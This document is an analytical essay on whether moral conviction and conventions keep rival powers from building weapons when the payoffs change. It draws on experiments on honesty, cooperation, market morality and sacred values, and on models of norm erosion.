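Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether a conspicuous label still helps people coordinate when their payoffs are slightly unequal. The label helped players match often when both earned the same from matching, but it lost much of its effect when their payoffs differed even minutely, and mismatches became common.

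In Parravano and Poulsen (2015), *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, raising the stakes improved coordination on the conspicuous option when payoffs were symmetric but made no difference when they were asymmetric. In the asymmetric games, people matched about as often as they would in an equilibrium where each player randomises, which is no more than half the time when there are two options.

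One explanation is that equal payoffs let people ask what "we" should choose and use the label to decide. Unequal payoffs make each player think about what the other wants, then about what the other expects her to want, and the two players can easily stop at different points in this reasoning.

This gives rivals reason to worry about payoff shifts that favour one side. If a new technology makes a limit of a hundred weapons per side slightly better for A and a limit of zero slightly better for B, neither number stands out as it did before.

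### Temptation and the future in the laboratory

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants under 32 combinations of payoffs and the chance of another round. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner until a random draw ended it, then started again with a newly assigned partner. They cooperated less when the gain from cheating or the loss from cooperating alone was larger, and more when another round was more likely.

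People had to learn to respond to the chance of another round. For one typical set of payoffs, the researchers estimated that raising that chance from about 10 to about 90 per cent increased initial cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth.

Their estimates for the fifteenth game, applied to the two powers, imply that with δ at 0.6, 52 per cent of players would begin by cooperating when T is 5, and 36 per cent when T is 7. With δ at 0.9, the figures are 76 and 62 per cent. Temptation thus seems to matter even with a long future, where p* hardly changes. The estimates also show cooperation falling gradually as temptation rises, but they come from a statistical model that assumes a smooth response, and an average over many pairs would look smooth even if each pair stopped cooperating suddenly.

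Dal Bó and Fréchette published a closer test of the thresholds in 2011. They kept T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and set R at 32, 40 or 48. Lowering R has much the same effect as raising T. For these three values of R, the minimum δ for cooperation to be an equilibrium was 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08, and the minimum for it to be risk dominant was 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39. Each of 266 students played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a δ of either 1/2 or 3/4.

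Cooperation declined with experience to a low level when it was not an equilibrium, and sometimes stayed low even when it was. When it was also risk dominant, it rose on average but still declined in several sessions. It reached high levels only when R and δ were high enough. Theory therefore predicts when restraint will fail better than when it will succeed, and a convention that barely meets the conditions is unreliable.

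### Why conventions can be both stubborn and fragile

In the blue and green societies, everyone had seen blue work, blue remained an equilibrium, and leaving early meant a large loss, whereas the players in Crawford and colleagues' games had only a label to go on, with no shared history. Precedent probably gives people firmer expectations than a label can, so an established limit may survive a small asymmetry that would have prevented rivals from agreeing on it in the first place. For the same reason, rivals who lose a limit after a payoff shift may find it much harder to settle on a new one.

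The repeated dilemmas differ from Guala and Mittone's experiment mainly in how long the temptation lasted. Participants in the dilemmas faced it in every round, in many cases over dozens of repeated games, and learned what paid, whereas Guala and Mittone's students faced it once, after nine rounds in which cheating had never paid. Habit could be enough to resist a brief temptation worth €3, but nobody has shown that it would survive years of a much larger one. A government would therefore be rash to rely on the 71 per cent figure when judging an enemy's restraint.

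## What changed payoffs do to moral conviction

With T at 5, two powers with a moral cost (m) of 1.5 restrain if each is at least 50 per cent confident that the other will restrain. If T rises to 5.25, each needs to be 67 per cent confident. At 5.5 each needs to be certain, and above that even certainty is not enough. When T reaches 7, a power gains 3 by cheating a rival that restrains, so a power with an m of 1.5 proceeds whatever it expects its rival to do. Only an m above 3 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.

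Trust can make up for weak conviction only while T is below 6. Suppose T is 7 and m is 2.5. If its rival restrains, a power gets 4.5 from proceeding and 4 from restraining. If its rival proceeds, it gets −0.5 from proceeding and 0 from restraining. It would therefore break a limit its rival was keeping, but it would not follow a rival that broke the limit first. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

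If moral conviction acts as a penalty for failing to hold back, a high enough T will outweigh anyone's conviction, but how high differs from person to person. Imagine a large number of officials who face the same choice, each sure that the other side will hold back, with values of m spread evenly from 0 to 6. When T is 5, the 83 per cent of officials with an m above 1 hold back. The share falls to 67 per cent when T is 6 and to 50 per cent when T is 7. Moral restraint should erode gradually, because someone with a strong enough conviction, unlike a party to a convention, has no reason to give way just because a less scrupulous colleague has.

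If conviction is a taboo, the share who hold back should be the same at every T. Alternatively, m may grow with T, since keeping a stolen fortune may feel worse than keeping a stolen coin. If m grows faster than T, greater temptation will make people more restrained.

### Lying for a few cents or fifty dollars

In a common test of honesty, people roll a die in private, report the number and receive money in proportion to it. Nobody can identify an individual liar, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) pooled 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On its scale, 0 means a group earned what honest people would have earned, and 1 means everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have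 gained by lying.

The possible gain ranged from a few cents to $50 and made hardly any difference to how much people lied. Across studies, each extra dollar was associated with a fall of 0.005 on the lying scale; between treatments within the same study, it was associated with a rise of 0.003. At the second rate, it would take about another $250 for everyone to tell the maximum lie, though a straight line is unreliable that far beyond the data. If people's costs of lying were spread evenly from nothing to $50, lying would have increased steadily as the gain rose. Since it didn't, most people's costs are probably either very small or above $50, or else they grow with the gain.

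Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people tell the truth. In one, they shifted participants' estimates of how often others claimed the higher payment, by more than 20 percentage points, but the participants' own reports did not change significantly. By the test that separates moral from quasi-moral norms, honesty here looks like a moral norm.

However, participants overclaimed less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could see the true result, even though a double-blind procedure protected participants from any material consequences. Only two of the explanations the researchers compared fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

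The wish to be seen as honest may be one reason why larger sums had so little effect. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy reported in 2017 that higher payments increased lying when people did not have to worry about exposure. In *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, higher payments increased dishonesty in games where one player tries to deceive another, but not when people reported private random draws. Two armed powers are much more like the players in deception games, so the die-roll experiments probably understate how sensitive conviction would be to temptation between rivals.

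### Fuller wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant gave a wallet to an employee at the counter, claimed to have found it in the street and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent card cases that held a key, a grocery list and the owner's name and email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45.

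Employees contacted the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets that held $94.15. In those countries, the reporting rate rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with $94.15.

A fixed moral cost does not easily explain this result. Since the rate rose by 11 points between the two sums, at least 11 in every 100 people would have kept the smaller sum but returned the larger. For them, the moral cost of keeping the wallet, including any concern for its owner, must have grown by more than the extra $80.70.

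Security cameras, onlookers and differences in lost-property laws between American states did not meaningfully change the pattern, so fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation. Concern for the owner was part of the explanation, because leaving out the key, which was useless to anyone but the owner, lowered reporting by 9.2 percentage points. Survey respondents also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money.

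Few people expected this. Cohn and colleagues asked 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results. The economists' average predictions were 69 per cent with no money, 69 per cent with the smaller sum and 66 per cent with the larger. Other people expected, on average, a fall from 73 to 55 per cent. Assuming that conscience stays the same as temptation grows leads to the same mistake.

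Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, points out that the person handing in the wallet had apparently just decided not to keep it, which may have encouraged the employee to be honest too. The assistants also handed in wallets that held no money, so this effect cannot explain the difference in return rates if it was the same for every wallet. But handing in a wallet with $94 sets a more impressive example than handing in one with no money. The employees were also at work, where keeping a stranger's money might seem worse than it would on an empty street.

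### What people accept for a mouse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech concluded in 2013 that markets erode moral values. They showed students in Bonn a video of mice suffocating in gas, then offered them €10 to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved. When participants decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less.

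They also gave some participants a list of rising offers. According to *Markets Tempt*, a blog post that quotes the original paper, 27.1 per cent refused even the highest offer, €50. Most participants therefore had a price of €50 or less, as the cost model predicts, but more than a quarter had either a higher price or none, and a list that stops at €50 can't show which.

The economists Breyer and Weimann (2014) disputed the conclusion about markets in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, arguing that the results support the opposite interpretation. They thought that a person who decides alone whether to give up €10 to save a mouse is in the same position as a shopper who decides whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate, which is an ordinary market decision.

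Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed another problem: participants who decided alone had done so once, while the traders had bargained for ten rounds. The researchers therefore tested one round and ten rounds, each with and without a market. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs to pay for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. Participants could share up to 20 francs with a partner, but then the researchers would not make the donation.

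| Would accept 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a significant difference, but the market did not. About 40 per cent of those who decided alone for ten rounds named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. The others changed their price between rounds. In their most scrupulous round, they resembled the people who decided once, but 89.5 per cent of them would accept 10 francs or less in at least one round. Perhaps having behaved well, or expecting to behave well later, made it easier to excuse a lapse.

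The figures for ten rounds count each person's lowest price. When Bartling and colleagues use the median instead, the share of those deciding alone falls from 69.4 to 57.1 per cent. The median is the fairer measure for most everyday conduct, but the lowest price matters more for an act that nobody can undo, such as a government building a weapon after refusing nine times. Repetition doesn't always weaken restraint, since people who reported repeatedly in the die-roll studies lied slightly less.

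Price clearly affected these choices. Among people who made a single decision alone, 41.2 per cent would accept 10 francs or less and 61.8 per cent would accept 20 or less. One possible reason why higher sums tempted people here, but not in the experiments with dice and wallets, is that the harm was fixed. The mouse's death is the same harm whether the person responsible gets €10 or €50, whereas keeping a wallet with more money in it is a bigger theft.

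If that is right, the effect of a higher T on moral restraint depends on why T rose. If a weapon has become more tempting because it would kill more people, it may also arouse more revulsion, which would raise m along with T. If the weapon has only become cheaper, using it brings a larger net gain but is no more wrong than before, so the simple cost model should be more accurate.

### If I don't, someone else will

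In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), the University of Bonn's announcement of the mouse experiment, Falk says that people in markets excuse themselves by thinking that someone else will buy or sell if they do not. This excuse can weaken a conviction even when T stays the same.

Whether changed payoffs should weaken a moral conviction depends on what the conviction is about. Suppose a power objects to a weapon only because of the harm its own decision would add. If somebody else would cause the same harm anyway with probability q, the moral penalty for building the weapon falls from m to m(1 − q). With T at 5 and m at 2.5, the power at first restrains whatever its rival does. Once q is above 0.2, it restrains only if it trusts its rival enough, and above 0.6 it cheats even a rival it trusts completely. But if the power objects to the act of building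 the weapon, whatever anyone else does, q makes no difference.

Experiments suggest that people reason in both ways, depending on whether a rule already covers the case. In the working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), people did not use the replacement excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could take their place. In the journal version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote more cautiously that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

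One way to understand this is that a norm prohibits the act itself, so people who break it can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done it. Without a norm, people have to judge the act by its consequences, and the excuse has some force. Conscience is therefore unreliable in the early years of a new technology, when few people have agreed on what is forbidden.

The excuse is also tempting when several people could cause the harm at once. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) describes an experiment in which members of groups of eight chose simultaneously whether to take money, and eight mice died if at least one member took it. More people took the money than when each decided alone about one mouse. The earlier *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech) reports that the less people thought their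 own choice mattered, the more likely they were to kill.

They have some excuse. If each of the other seven has a 46 per cent chance of taking the money, as in the original experiment, the chance that all seven refuse is only about 1.3 per cent, so taking the money kills about a tenth of a mouse on average. But if everyone reasons this way, the mice are almost certain to die.

When a single breach does the damage, a small change in individual conscience can have a large effect, which complicates the prediction that moral restraint erodes gradually. If eight states each have a 90 per cent chance of refusing to build some weapon, the chance that none builds it is 43 per cent. If a higher T reduces each state's chance of refusing to 80 per cent, the chance that none builds it falls to 17 per cent.

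### When a payment changes the motive

In the cases so far, the gain from an act changed but people's understanding of the act did not. A payment can change that understanding too. The best-known example is from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents often arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, the researchers introduced a fine at six of the centres. Parents who were more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, then worth a little under $3.

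The fine reduced the material payoff from being late, but lateness increased. Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week. The average rose to about 16 while the fine was in force and was almost 19 after the researchers removed it. At the other four centres, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

One explanation is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a generous teacher, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out, meaning that a material incentive displaces a moral one. If the fine f removes the moral cost m, a late parent's net gain changes from T − m to T − f, so lateness becomes more attractive whenever f is smaller than m. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

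Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out a more ordinary explanation. The parents' contract did not say what would happen if they were late, so some may have worried that the centre would eventually expel their child. When the centre introduced only a small fine, they could infer that nothing so serious was likely. That would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents would still remember this.

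Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, found the same result at ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they had records for each family, and lateness rose most among the families that had been late most often before the fine. So the fine seems to have weakened restraint more in people who already had little of it than in conscientious people.

The effect has not appeared everywhere. In online surveys about the day-care case in 2020, people said they would be late less often if fined, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Lateness also fell in a French city that began fining parents at its municipal day-care centres. The city had involved parents in planning the change and emphasised the burden lateness placed on staff. It charged more for longer delays and could exclude a child as a last resort. These differences suggest that a penalty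 need not displace a moral reason if those who impose it keep stating that reason.

Compensation or small penalties could lead rivals to treat a prohibited act as something they may do if they pay for it. If a treaty charged a modest fee for each forbidden weapon, governments might budget for the fee. A large penalty could still deter them, but restraint would then depend on someone's willingness to impose it.

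### Offers that cause offence

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals, but 46 per cent of the settlers and 54 per cent of the students also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify such a compromise. The researchers called participants who held this view moral absolutists.

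Each participant considered one of three versions of a deal. In one set written for settlers, the basic version required Israel to give up 99 per cent of the West Bank in return for peace and two states. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, instead of the added money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

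Non-absolutist settlers and students became less hostile to a deal when it included an extra material benefit. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, even when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of terrorism. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists, and among absolutist settlers it cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter. It did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

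A better offer met more resistance, which a fixed moral penalty cannot explain. A simple taboo cannot explain it either, because it would have produced the same refusal each time. But people lose nothing by refusing an imaginary billion dollars. Earlier experimenters had suspected that many such values are only "pseudosacred", because people find ways to compromise when keeping them would require an extreme sacrifice. Some statements by leaders also suggest that a principle can be less absolute than it sounds. Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview in which Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, demanded that Israel apologize for 1948 and said the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return.

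Recent reviews still rely on this research. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could well backfire. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) is more careful about who the findings apply to. It notes that the most direct evidence from brain scans comes from two studies that selected participants for their extreme views, so their results may reveal little about other people, such as the officials who make most decisions about armament.

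The anger also seems to have been a response to being offered payment for something they thought should not be for sale. Payoffs between rivals more often shift because of a development in a laboratory or factory, such as a cheaper weapon, which does not insult anyone. So the experiments support the idea that some people refuse to trade, but they give little reason to expect that a technical advance would make such people more determined.

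### From students to cabinets

No one in these experiments could gain more than about $100 in real money. In one, 27 per cent of students refused €50 for a mouse, but we can infer very little from that about what they would do for €5 million, and less about what a government would do if it thought a weapon would decide a war. Surveys about using nuclear weapons describe gains on that scale, but the gains are hypothetical. The die-roll and wallet experiments show that m can keep up with T over a modest range, but nobody has shown that it does so over a range of millions.

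Officials also face a different kind of temptation from a student who can pocket €10. When a minister approves a weapon, the gain is the safety of people the minister has a duty to protect, so the reasons for proceeding are moral too. An official who would never take a bribe might find those reasons very hard to resist. The experiments on size of gain mostly set conscience against self-interest, so they may overstate how well conviction would hold in a cabinet that feared for its country.

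Much then depends on whether one official can authorise a weapon or veto it. Suppose eight officials each have a 46 per cent chance of favouring the weapon and decide independently. The chance that it goes ahead is above 99 per cent if any one of them can authorise it, but about 0.2 per cent if any one of them can veto it. A veto also makes it harder for officials to excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would do it anyway, because an official who refuses stops the weapon. But the excuse is true if the head of government can dismiss anyone who refuses and appoint someone more willing.

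## When some parties restrain from conviction and others from expectation

Any sizeable group of states or officials is likely to include some who would hold back whatever the others did and some who would hold back only if others did too. Members who hold back from conviction can influence the rest without arguing, because the rest can count on their restraint.

### How many convinced parties it takes

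Suppose many powers meet in random pairs, and a share u of them restrain unconditionally. The others are conditional players who care only about material payoffs and believe that players like themselves restrain half the time. In their eyes, the chance that a partner will restrain is

u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.5 + 0.5u.

When T is 3, p* is 2/3, so the conditional players restrain if u, the share of the group that restrains from conviction, is at least a third. Without that third, the conditional players would all proceed, because even odds that others will restrain are not enough for them. Conviction alone would restrain only a third of the group, but everyone restrains when the conditional players also expect enough restraint from others.

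If conditional players expect one another to restrain with probability b, the share of convinced powers they need to restrain themselves is (p* − b)/(1 − b). The last column of the table sets b to zero, which might be its value after a collapse in which every conditional player has begun to proceed.

| T | p* | Share needed if b is 0.5 | Share needed if b is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |
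| **3.5** | 0.80 | 60% | 80% |
| **3.8** | 0.91 | 82% | 91% |

When temptation (T) is 3, a group in which a third of the parties are convinced can therefore maintain restraint through a period of doubt, but cannot restore it once it has collapsed. Raising T to 3.5 nearly doubles the share of convinced parties needed to get through the same doubt.

The conditional players also have to know roughly how many convinced powers there are, so secret convictions don't help. If everyone knows the number and knows that the others know it, b should rise towards 1. The group may then go years without needing the convinced powers, until a scare lowers b.

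Once T exceeds R in a single encounter, a power with no moral cost will not restrain itself, however many of the others are convinced. A power with a moderate moral cost may still do so if enough of the others are convinced. With T at 5, a power with a moral cost of 1.2 needs to be 80 per cent confident that the other side will restrain itself, which again takes a convinced share of 60 per cent.

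Above T = 6, the effect reverses. When T is 7, a power gains 3 by proceeding against a power that holds back and 2 by proceeding against one that proceeds, so each additional convinced power makes proceeding more attractive. A power with a moral cost of 2.5 holds back only if it expects no more than half of its partners to hold back. If b is 0.5, it proceeds if there are any convinced powers.

### Being known to restrain whatever happens

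Between two rivals, A's unconditional restraint helps greatly when T is 3, because B also restrains once it knows that A will. When T is 5, the same knowledge gives a self-interested B no reason to restrain. B collects 5 in every round, and A gets nothing. Caring more about future rounds doesn't change B's choice, because A will restrain in those rounds whatever B does. An AI developer that pauses unilaterally may face this problem if its rivals care only about getting ahead.

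Conditional restraint avoids exploitation. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect, and a "partner" strategy if it is nice and can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. Anyone facing a partner strategy does best by cooperating fully. Unconditional restraint is nice, but it is not a partner strategy when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R).

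A power can also combine conviction with punishment. A power that thinks the weapon is wrong can't punish a breach by building it too, but it might cut off trade or aid. Suppose this response lowers B's payoff by 2 in every round in which B proceeds. The table shows B's total gain or loss from proceeding in every round instead of restraining, when δ is 0.6.

| A's policy | B's gain when T is 5 | B's gain when T is 7 | If A wrongly expects B to proceed |
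|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional restraint** | 2.5 | 7.5 | A still restrains |
| **Conditional restraint (trigger strategy)** | −2 | 0 | A may proceed |
| **Conviction with a penalty** | −2.5 | 2.5 | A still restrains |

Conviction with a penalty deters B when T is 5, and a false alarm doesn't lead A to build the weapon. But the penalty has to increase with the temptation, and when T is 7 it must be above 3. Punishing also usually harms the punisher. After a breach, a self-interested power may decide that punishing is no longer worth the harm to itself, whereas a power that thinks breaches deserve punishment is more likely to carry out its threat.

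Withholding a benefit is the penalty that burdens punishers least. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, describes a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for any colleague too sick to work. Sugden's rule of good standing applies here too, so workers who refuse to contribute get nothing if they fall sick before making up for it, and punishing them saves their colleagues money. Rivals who trade little and share no institutions have less to withhold from each other.

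A power that would never retaliate also has some reason to hide the fact. With T at 5 and δ at 0.6, B will restrain if it thinks there is at least a 56 per cent chance that A is following the trigger strategy, so A can bluff, but only until B tests whether A will retaliate.

### A minority that stopped an unravelling

When two self-interested players both know which round is last, restraint should unravel backward from that round. But David Kreps and colleagues showed in theory that such players may cooperate for most of the game if they think their partner might be a conditional cooperator, since keeping the partner's goodwill until near the end would then be in their interest.

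*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a month-long experiment. The 94 people who completed it played up to 400 ten-round games with anonymous, randomly chosen partners over 20 weekdays. The payoffs in each round were 7 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 5 for mutual cooperation (R), 3 for mutual defection (P) and 1 for cooperating with a defector (S). During the first week, players began to defect in earlier and earlier rounds, but the pattern changed little for the rest of the month.

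Mao and colleagues call almost 40 per cent of the players resilient cooperators. In at least 80 per cent of their games after the first week, they cooperated for as long as their partner did. As a result, they earned less than the other players on every day after the first.

The payoffs help explain why such a minority could stop the unravelling. Suppose 40 per cent of partners never defect first and all the others defect from round 8. A player who also defects from round 8 can expect 10.6 points over the last three rounds. A player who waits until round 10 scores 2 fewer points against an early defector but 4 more against a resilient cooperator, and can expect 11. Defecting before round 8 no longer has an advantage over waiting.

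These cooperators retaliated within a game, so their cooperation was conditional. But they still offered cooperation to each new partner after learning that most people would eventually betray them, which is more than a convention would lead them to do. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is evidence that a minority can resist a constant temptation, but it doesn't show whether they would resist a growing one.

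### A small group of internalizers

A minority can also matter when many breaches go unseen. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, simulated groups whose members choose in each round whether to pay a cost c towards a larger benefit that the group shares. Each member knows the chance that others will observe its choice in that round. This chance varies at random between 0 and 1, so about half of all actions go unobserved. Members whom the others catch defecting lose their share of the benefit. A member cooperates if

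(chance of observation) × (share of the benefit) ≥ (1 − π)c.

A member with π = 0 cooperates only when the expected loss from being caught is large enough, while one with π = 1 cooperates even when nobody is looking. πc is therefore a moral cost, and it grows in proportion to c, what a member gives up by cooperating.

At the start, 2 per cent of the population are norm internalizers. Their π moves towards 1 when a majority of the others cooperate, and towards 0 otherwise. The other members either adjust π to whatever gives them the highest payoff or never change it. Groups compete, members sometimes migrate, and those who do well leave more offspring. For comparison, Odouard and colleagues also ran the simulations with unconditional cooperators in place of the internalizers.

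Internalizers never became a majority. In the settings where they made the most difference, they averaged about 10 per cent of the population, and most of the extra cooperation came from other members. When the benefit was only a little more than the minimum needed for cooperation to survive, internalizers usually at least doubled the cooperation beyond what random errors would produce. Cooperation failed at smaller benefits even with internalizers present, and it succeeded without them at larger ones. In this model, a minority of internalizers therefore protects cooperation against a moderate payoff shift but not a large one.

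Internalizers indirectly strengthened punishment. Their cooperation increased the common benefit, so anyone caught defecting had more to lose, and self-interested members cooperated more often. Highly cooperative groups stayed highly cooperative 96 per cent of the time when internalizers made up more than a fifth of the group, compared with 76 per cent when there were fewer.

Internalizers also strengthened group selection, the advantage that cooperative groups have over others. Because internalizers copy the majority, a group in which 60 per cent cooperate tends to move towards full cooperation, and one in which 40 per cent do tends to move towards none. This widens the differences between groups, on which group selection acts. In the version of the model that placed groups on a map, internalizers also helped to end long periods of low cooperation. Without internalizers, a round of low cooperation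 had a 33 per cent chance of belonging to a slump of more than 3,000 rounds, compared with 3 per cent when they were present. The version without a map did not show this effect.

These internalizers don't hold a moral norm in the strict sense, because they internalize defection as readily as cooperation. Groups with many of them found it slightly harder to recover from low cooperation. Their numbers also fell once a group was cooperating, because they kept cooperating to their own disadvantage when nobody was watching and others did not. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, by contrast, the pressure to internalize did not depend on what the majority did, and the level of internalization was more stable. Odouard and colleagues' results depended on both punishment and competition between groups, so they fit officials within a state better than two states facing each other.

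### How a convention becomes a duty

Hume thought that people first respect one another's property out of self-interest. In a small society, everyone can see that each theft threatens an arrangement they all need. In a large one, the danger seems remote, and people are tempted to make exceptions for themselves. But Hume points out in *Of the origin of justice and property* that they still notice when others break the rules, because no temptation clouds their judgement. They sympathise with the victims, call the breach a vice, and come to judge their own conduct the same way.

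In Sugden's account, if I have good grounds to expect you to follow a rule, and you deliberately break it and harm me, I resent it. Bystanders who follow the rule themselves sympathise with my resentment, so what everyone expected becomes what everyone thinks people ought to do. In *Is there a distinction between morality and convention?*, Sugden (2008) argues that this account is compatible with the evidence that even young children treat moral and conventional rules differently.

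Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, argues that a rule is likely to acquire moral force when almost everyone follows it and anyone who follows it benefits if the people they deal with follow it too. A convention must also be self-enforcing, so mutual restraint in a single encounter stops being a convention once T rises from 3 to 5. It still meets both conditions for moral force as long as both sides keep restraining themselves, because each still wants the other to do so. On this account, a rule can keep its moral force after people no longer have the interest in following it that gave rise to that force.

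How much protection this gives depends on what people have come to think is wrong. Suppose a power feels a moral cost of 1.5, but only for betraying a rival that restrains. With T at 3, its p* falls from 67 to 44 per cent. If it feels the same cost for proceeding whatever the rival does, p* falls to 17 per cent instead. In both cases, powers that are certain of each other's restraint can restrain until T reaches 5.5, whereas a bare convention would fail at 4.

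Hume offers some reasons why the narrower conviction might grow into the broader one. People tend to apply a general rule beyond the cases that gave rise to it. Politicians praise those who keep the rule, parents teach it to their children, and anyone who cares about their reputation has a reason to treat it as inviolable. But Hume thought sympathy with the public interest was "too weak to controul our passions". He also thought large societies needed governments to enforce their rules, but states have no government above them.

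Restraint also depends on power. Sugden discusses a later work in which Hume imagined creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. Hume thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. A technical advance that left one rival helpless would put it in much the same position. Sugden replies that people who already practice mutual aid may extend it to those who can't contribute, out of humanity or by stretching the rule slightly. It is much less certain that victorious powers would do the same for a defeated rival.

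### How conviction hollows out

Change in the other direction is harder to see, because people may keep following and praising a rule after they have stopped believing in it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he tried to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini himself privately doubted that the Shah would fall.

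In Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. The social rewards for supporting a side grow with the number of people who already support it. A person who says something they don't believe sacrifices some integrity, and sacrifices more the further the statement is from their private opinion. The model assumes that people ignore their own effect on the outcome, which is reasonable for one citizen among millions but not for one of two rival powers. It therefore fits opinion within a country or a large bureaucracy best.

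Kuran's numerical examples show that unanimous public support for a government reveals little about how easily that support could collapse. In one, everybody supports the government, and no rumour about the strength of the opposition could change that. In another, everybody supports it too, but 80 per cent would end up opposing it if people came to believe that more than half of the public did. In a third, a belief that just over 20 per cent opposed it would be enough to turn everyone. Private discontent alone does not set off the change, because each person still has a reason to keep quiet. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) gives a similar explanation of the sudden collapse of the East European governments in 1989.

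The same thing could happen to a prohibition on a weapon. Suppose T is 3.5 and conditional players believe that 60 per cent of the group would restrain unconditionally. They therefore expect restraint 80 per cent of the time, which is just enough for them to restrain too. In fact, only 20 per cent are convinced, and another 40 per cent only say they are. If the conditional players learn this, the restraint they expect falls to 60 per cent. That would be too low even if T returned to 3, so the discovery could end restraint even without a change in payoffs.

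Until then, a party that only professes conviction can resist temptation about as well as one that holds it. If a power no longer feels a moral penalty of 1.5 but expects condemnation that would hurt it just as much, it will respond to a rise in T to 5 as it would have before. This restraint disappears if the power can break the norm in secret or learns that the others have doubts too. A change in payoffs can expose those doubts by tempting the least convinced party to break the norm first, since the others may then condemn the breach less than everyone had expected.

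Those who still believe in the rule would probably hold out longest. Kuran uses this kind of conviction to explain why some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal even after he had fallen, at great risk to themselves. But once the others have abandoned restraint, only a large majority of believers can bring them back by example.

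## States under changed payoffs in nuclear non-use and the landmine ban

A state can hold a moral norm only through the convictions of certain people in it or through laws that take the place of conviction. Its leader may think an act is wrong. Officers and civil servants may think so and resist planning for it. Voters may think so and punish a leader who disagrees. Or a past parliament may have prohibited the act in a law that today's ministers obey without having thought much about it.

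Who holds the moral conviction makes little difference while payoffs stay the same, but it can matter when they change. A leader who has no objection to a weapon may hold back only because voters would be disgusted. The voters hold the moral norm, and the leader acts on an expectation about them. If an opinion poll persuaded the leader that voters would forgive the weapon's use, restraint could end even though nobody's convictions had changed. Similarly, an official who obeys a ban because it is the law will hold back until the law changes, and legislators can change it when the payoffs change.

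### How norms spread among states

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners acting mostly out of conviction try to persuade governments to accept the norm. Once enough governments have accepted it, others follow quickly in what they called a cascade. They thought this rarely happens before about a third of states have joined. In the last stage, laws, bureaucracies and professional training make compliance a habit, and people stop arguing about the norm.

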